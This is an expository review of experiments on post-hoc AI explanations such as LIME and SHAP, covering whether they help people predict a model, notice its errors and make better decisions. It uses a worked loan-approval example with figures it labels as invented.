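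In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. Twenty-four used LIME and 22 used SHAP. Most participants had never used such explainers before. The black box was a neural network that classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced using five features.

Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had relied on what they knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations. The new names stop participants from using common sense to answer, which may have affected the house price questions in the SHAP chart study, but they also make the task less like real use.

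The participants first studied explanations for three homes that the network had classified as low-price. They then answered four questions about each of two new homes in the same class, such as which two features had the most influence. The network classified the first home with high confidence and the second with less. The second lay closer to the decision boundary, where a small change could have led to a different class. Participants gained 2 points for each correct answer, lost 1 for each wrong one, and scored 0 for "I do not know".

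| Explainer | Clear case | Case near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

The average fell by about a third with SHAP and rose slightly with LIME, though the rise could be due to chance. Applicants who narrowly fail to get a loan are also close to a boundary, and they may have the most reason to study their explanation.

However, there was only one home of each kind, and the one near the boundary always came second. The drop could therefore have come from that particular home or from tiredness, although practice should have had the opposite effect. A better test would use many cases at different distances from the boundary, in random order.

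The design of the SHAP charts may have contributed. Participants complained that the scale changed from chart to chart, so a feature got a long bar even when all the scores were small. An applicant with scores of 21.25 and 16.25 would have the same chart as one with scores of 2.125 and 1.625. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale. LIME was confusing for a different reason, because it gave different ranges for the same feature in two homes of the same class.

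People's impressions were again a poor measure of their understanding. The researchers asked 20 participants which home had been harder, and 15 named the first, often because they had since got used to the charts. None of these 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly. Confidence matched performance among the SHAP users, but not among the LIME users.

Experience also had mixed effects. More experienced participants did better with SHAP, but less experienced ones scored higher with LIME, where the researchers noticed that confident experts often answered faster and did worse.

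### Predicting what the model will do

Jalali and colleagues also showed participants an explanation for one home from each price class, then asked them to predict the network's output for two homes that it had misclassified. SHAP users predicted correctly in 15 of 44 attempts (34 per cent) and LIME users in 20 of 48 (42 per cent). Guessing among the three classes would give 33 per cent.

Misclassified homes make this test hard, because someone who correctly works out that a home belongs in the medium class gets the answer wrong if the network classified it as low-price. They also make the test useful, because it can then distinguish people who understand the network from those who only understand house prices.

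The participants then saw further explanations of homes near the decision boundary, some classified correctly and some not, and tried the same two homes again. Correct predictions rose to 23 of 44 (52 per cent) with SHAP and 31 of 48 (65 per cent) with LIME. Seeing cases near the boundary may well be more helpful than seeing a model's clearest cases. However, no group tried the two homes again without the extra explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from the second attempt alone.

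### Chart reading and knowledge of the explainer

These tests measure different abilities, so a good result on one says little about the others.

| Study | Reading what is shown | Predicting the model's output | Recognising what a format leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | One question per explanation | Some of these questions | One question per explanation |
| Collaris and colleagues | Most questions | No | One question in nine |
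| Jalali and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chromik, *Making SHAP Rap* | No | Yes | No |

Only the last column comes close to testing knowledge of the explainer. Readers have to know how to interpret the bars of an importance chart to say that it doesn't show the direction of an effect. But none of the four studies included a question about who was in SHAP's background data or how far LIME's altered copies differed from the case. People could get full marks in most of the studies without knowing that these choices exist.

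The four studies also don't show how much such knowledge would help, because none of them taught it to some readers and withheld it from others. Self-reported AI knowledge is a poor substitute, because someone can know how to train a neural network and still not know what a SHAP score compares.

A lender could run the missing experiment with the table of statements from the start of this section. One group of readers would see only the two SHAP scores. A second group would also see the sentence "These shares don't show how far the risk would fall without either problem". A third would first work through the short tutorial on the loan model. If the second group did as well as the third on the statement about removing late payments, the added sentence would be enough for that purpose. To test more than whether readers can repeat the warning, the lender should also include statements about things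 it doesn't mention, such as whether the score applies to everyone with late payments.

Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings can solve the whole problem, because any explanation leaves out far more than it could list. They suggest pairing explanations so that one gives the information people wrongly think they have got from the other. For instance, an importance chart beside a decision surface would show whether the two features on the surface are the most important ones. For our applicant, the lender could put the two SHAP scores next to the model's prediction without late payments, 20 per cent, so that readers would not need to subtract 21.25 from 70. Readers would have more to read, though, and Xuan and colleagues leave testing whether such pairs reduce misreadings to future work.

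## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

Loan officers can read an explanation correctly and still make no better decisions with it. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on decisions with a right answer. People who saw a model's predictions with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the predictions alone. If the standard deviation of officers' accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point.

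### Three different outcomes

Experiments on explanations measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they notice when it is wrong, and whether they make better decisions with it.

A loan officer might correctly predict that the model will refuse an applicant, but not know that this applicant would have repaid the loan. Another might notice that a prediction is wrong because a clerk entered someone else's late payments, without knowing how the model works. Officers who follow an accurate model more often will usually make better decisions, even if they never notice its mistakes.

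### Four conditions

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, the lender can take 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows and have officers approve or refuse each one. It assigns the officers at random to work alone, with the model's predictions, or with predictions and explanations. As a fourth condition, it tests the model alone. Because the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, the results are less informative about the kinds of applicant it used to refuse.

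The results in this table are invented. The model is right about 80 of the 100 loans.

| Condition | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | – | – | – | 70 |
| Model alone | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Officer with predictions | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 76 |
| Officer with predictions and explanations | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 76 |

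With explanations, the officers agree with the model on 80 loans instead of 72, but they still make 76 correct decisions because they follow four more right predictions and four more wrong ones. A lender that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations had improved the officers' decisions.

Leaving out a condition would also mislead the lender. If it didn't test officers who saw only predictions, it would compare 76 with 70 and credit the explanations with a gain that came from the predictions. It would also need to test the model alone to notice that officers using the model are four points less accurate than the model by itself.

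### Recent evidence on decisions and over-reliance

Haag's results show how much the choice of comparison matters. People with predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people with predictions alone. The figures come from different sets of studies, so one can't subtract them, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the predictions.

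Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for faults such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. In the high-risk studies, explanations improved decisions by 0.28 standard deviations. In the low-risk studies, the improvement was 0.05, which could be due to chance.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature scores added 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between them could be due to chance. These figures measure accuracy, not whether people followed the model at the right times.

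An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed right advice and how often they corrected wrong advice. Participants received advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When it was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, these results should not be taken as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

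Agreeing with an AI more often can still improve people's decisions if its advice is usually right. If both changes are taken at face value, people's accuracy would rise by 0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3, or about 3.3 percentage points, with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, and fall slightly with one that is right 30 per cent of the time. In the invented loan example, the gain was zero because the explanations made officers much more willing to follow wrong predictions.

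Fluent text may be especially likely to make people trust an explanation too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, hypothesizing that this will stop people from rejecting good advice without making them accept bad advice equally often.

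### Predicting the model from its explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In one test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other test, participants saw a case and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of that case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

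LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability, which would give away the answer if people had to predict the model's output for the same case. The researchers therefore never explained the cases that people had to predict. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and people couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

Thirty-two students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics gave about 2,100 answers. One neural network judged whether sentences from film reviews were favourable, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7 per cent of the outputs for the reviews and 70.7 per cent for the personal data. The next table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added, with the margin of error at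 95 per cent confidence.

| Method | What people saw | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | Changes, step by step, that flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototypes | The most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | A combination of the above | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

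Only LIME on the income data had a clear effect. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, only prototypes had a clear effect, adding 9.5 points on the altered cases. Showing people all four kinds of explanation at once didn't clearly help. Two clear results in 20 comparisons is not strong evidence, because chance would produce about one. But the margins of error are so wide that some of the other methods could have helped by several points without the study detecting it.

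LIME and Anchors are model-agnostic. Hase and Bansal also describe their decision boundary method as model-agnostic, although it breaks ties using the network's internal signals. The prototype method is a neural network that makes its own predictions, so it replaces the black box instead of explaining it.

The explanations gave people little help in predicting how the network would rate one altered sentence. The network rated the original, about a "bittersweet" film, as favourable. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The Anchors rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the new one. LIME gave all five of its words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would hardly matter, but the network rated the new sentence as unfavourable. Only 7 of 13 answers about this sentence were correct.

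Explanations that help people predict a model's output don't necessarily improve their decisions. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* that LIME and SHAP greatly helped lay people understand forecasts of a consultancy's sales. This finding doesn't show whether the company would sell more by using those explanations.

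### Noticing the model's mistakes

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its errors, according to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model with two or eight features, and saw either its formula or only its predictions. The rest worked without a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built the models to predict the same prices for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so that only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

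| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average distance from the model's prediction | Average error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Predictions only, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Predictions only, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
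| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The two-feature formula made the model much easier to predict. But people who saw it didn't follow the model more closely, and their own estimates were no more accurate. On these ordinary apartments, people with a model made more accurate estimates than people without one, and the model alone was more accurate still.

The test ended with two unusual apartments that the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the order was reversed. People without a model were the most accurate, people with one came next, and the model alone was worst. People who could see the formula made larger errors than those who couldn't. The other apartment was invented and had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Here too, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price. A repeat with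 750 people and typical American prices gave much the same results.

The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. It no longer made participants worse at catching the model's mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. A lender could similarly ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the model, and flag files unlike those in the training data.

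These experiments tested a visible formula, not a post hoc explainer. A chart of SHAP scores could distract officers in the same way, but it might not because it shows less than a full formula.

### Random explanations as a control

An explanation can seem helpful even if it contains no information. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested for this by giving some of their 796 participants bar charts of random numbers. Participants saw charts for two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, and the Los Angeles model did worse.

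| Bars showed | Data with 19 features | Data with 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% correct | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

On the larger set of features, SHAP's 69.5 per cent is a gain of 19.5 points over a coin toss, but only 9.3 points over random bars. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown random bars chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them. This strategy would have given the right answer for six of the ten listings with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which fits the results.

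For its own test, the lender could add a group of officers who see the real predictions with random scores. If they made equally good decisions as officers with real SHAP scores, the content of the explanations would not be the reason for any improvement.

### Heat maps and example pictures

A heat map can help a viewer catch an error if the model relied on the wrong part of the picture. Suppose a classifier labels a dog a wolf because of the snow behind it. The map highlights the snow, which gives the viewer a reason to doubt the label. But if the error came from the dog's ears, the map highlights the ears, as it might for a real wolf, so the viewer may not notice the mistake.

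A classifier's answer can be right even when its map highlights the background. In an invented example, a classifier labels 100 photographs of dogs and wolves and gets 80 right. Its maps highlight the background in 5 of the 20 photographs it gets wrong and in 8 of the 80 it gets right. A viewer who reversed the answer whenever the map highlighted the background would correct 5 errors and introduce 8, so accuracy would fall from 80 to 77 per cent, even if the maps were completely faithful to the model.

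Haag's averages can't show how often heat maps help, because they combine heat maps and charts in one category, feature scores. Controlled tests of heat maps need the same four conditions as the loan test, with separate results for photographs the model gets right and for those it gets wrong.

Explanations that show pictures of similar cases have had good results in at least one experiment. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, asked 33 staff members of an American research laboratory to identify leaves with the help of a classifier that was right 71 per cent of the time. The explanations showed labelled leaves from the training data that resembled the new leaf, including some from other species. Participants decided whether to follow each recommendation and then learned whether they had made the right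 choice.

Yang and colleagues define appropriate trust as following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. The example pictures increased it considerably, by 0.84 standard deviations in one comparison, and people followed fewer wrong recommendations. Photographs worked far better than circular charts of the leaves' measurements, by 1.90 standard deviations.

This doesn't necessarily mean people understood the classifier. They also learned from the pictures what a hazel leaf looks like, which would help even if the classifier had used different evidence. Comparing them with a group that saw labelled leaves chosen without reference to the classifier could separate the two effects. The photographs, unlike the circular charts, also let people notice details missing from the 14 measurements the classifier used.

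The method finds similar leaves using the classifier's internal representation of them, so it isn't model-agnostic. A model-agnostic version would have to measure similarity from the leaves' features alone, and might choose less useful examples.

### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the task limits how much explanations can help. If officers already decide 95 of 100 cases correctly with predictions alone, explanations can correct at most five more. If the task is far beyond them, they can't judge whether the model's reasons are good. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI because they were less able to tell whether an answer was correct.

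The explanation also has to suit the task. Haag suggests this may be why no type of explanation performed best overall. Counterfactuals may help someone exploring how a model behaves, for example, but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. Haag also cites an investment experiment in which explanations changed how people weighed the available information, sometimes for the worse.

Another difference is whether the person knows something that the model doesn't. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts well how often people go to the cinema, but that you should ignore if you learn that someone has just broken a leg. Suppose a bank tells a loan officer that it recorded an applicant's late payments by mistake. Unlike a SHAP score of 21.25, a counterfactual shows the officer what to do with this knowledge, because it gives the model's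 prediction without the late payments, 20 per cent.

The model's predictions may also reflect information that the person lacks. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made predictions and could hand each task over to an AI system. Those who had seen explanations of its logic became better at judging their own performance, and they handed over tasks more often and more effectively. This happened only when the explanations showed them that the AI's logic differed from their own. An explanation that confirms what officers already believe may therefore do little to improve their decisions.

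Finally, an explanation helps people catch errors only if checking it costs less than doing the task again. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is wrong about one application in five and each wrong decision costs the lender $1,000. A full reassessment would catch 80 per cent of the errors, saving an average of $160 per application, but would take an officer two hours, at a cost of $120. If the officer could catch half the errors by spending five minutes checking the explanation against the applicant's documents, the lender would save $100 for about $5 of the officer's time. (This ignores right predictions that the officer wrongly overturns.)

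Many explanations don't allow such a check. An officer can compare a record of late payments with bank statements, but can't tell whether attributing 21.25 points to them is reasonable without assessing the applicant's risk independently. The officer then has to either spend two hours on that assessment or accept the model's output without checking it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance: helping people understand the system and its reliability, and encouraging them to consider the evidence for themselves. The leaf photographs made it easy to consider the evidence because anyone could check whether the new leaf's picture matched the others.
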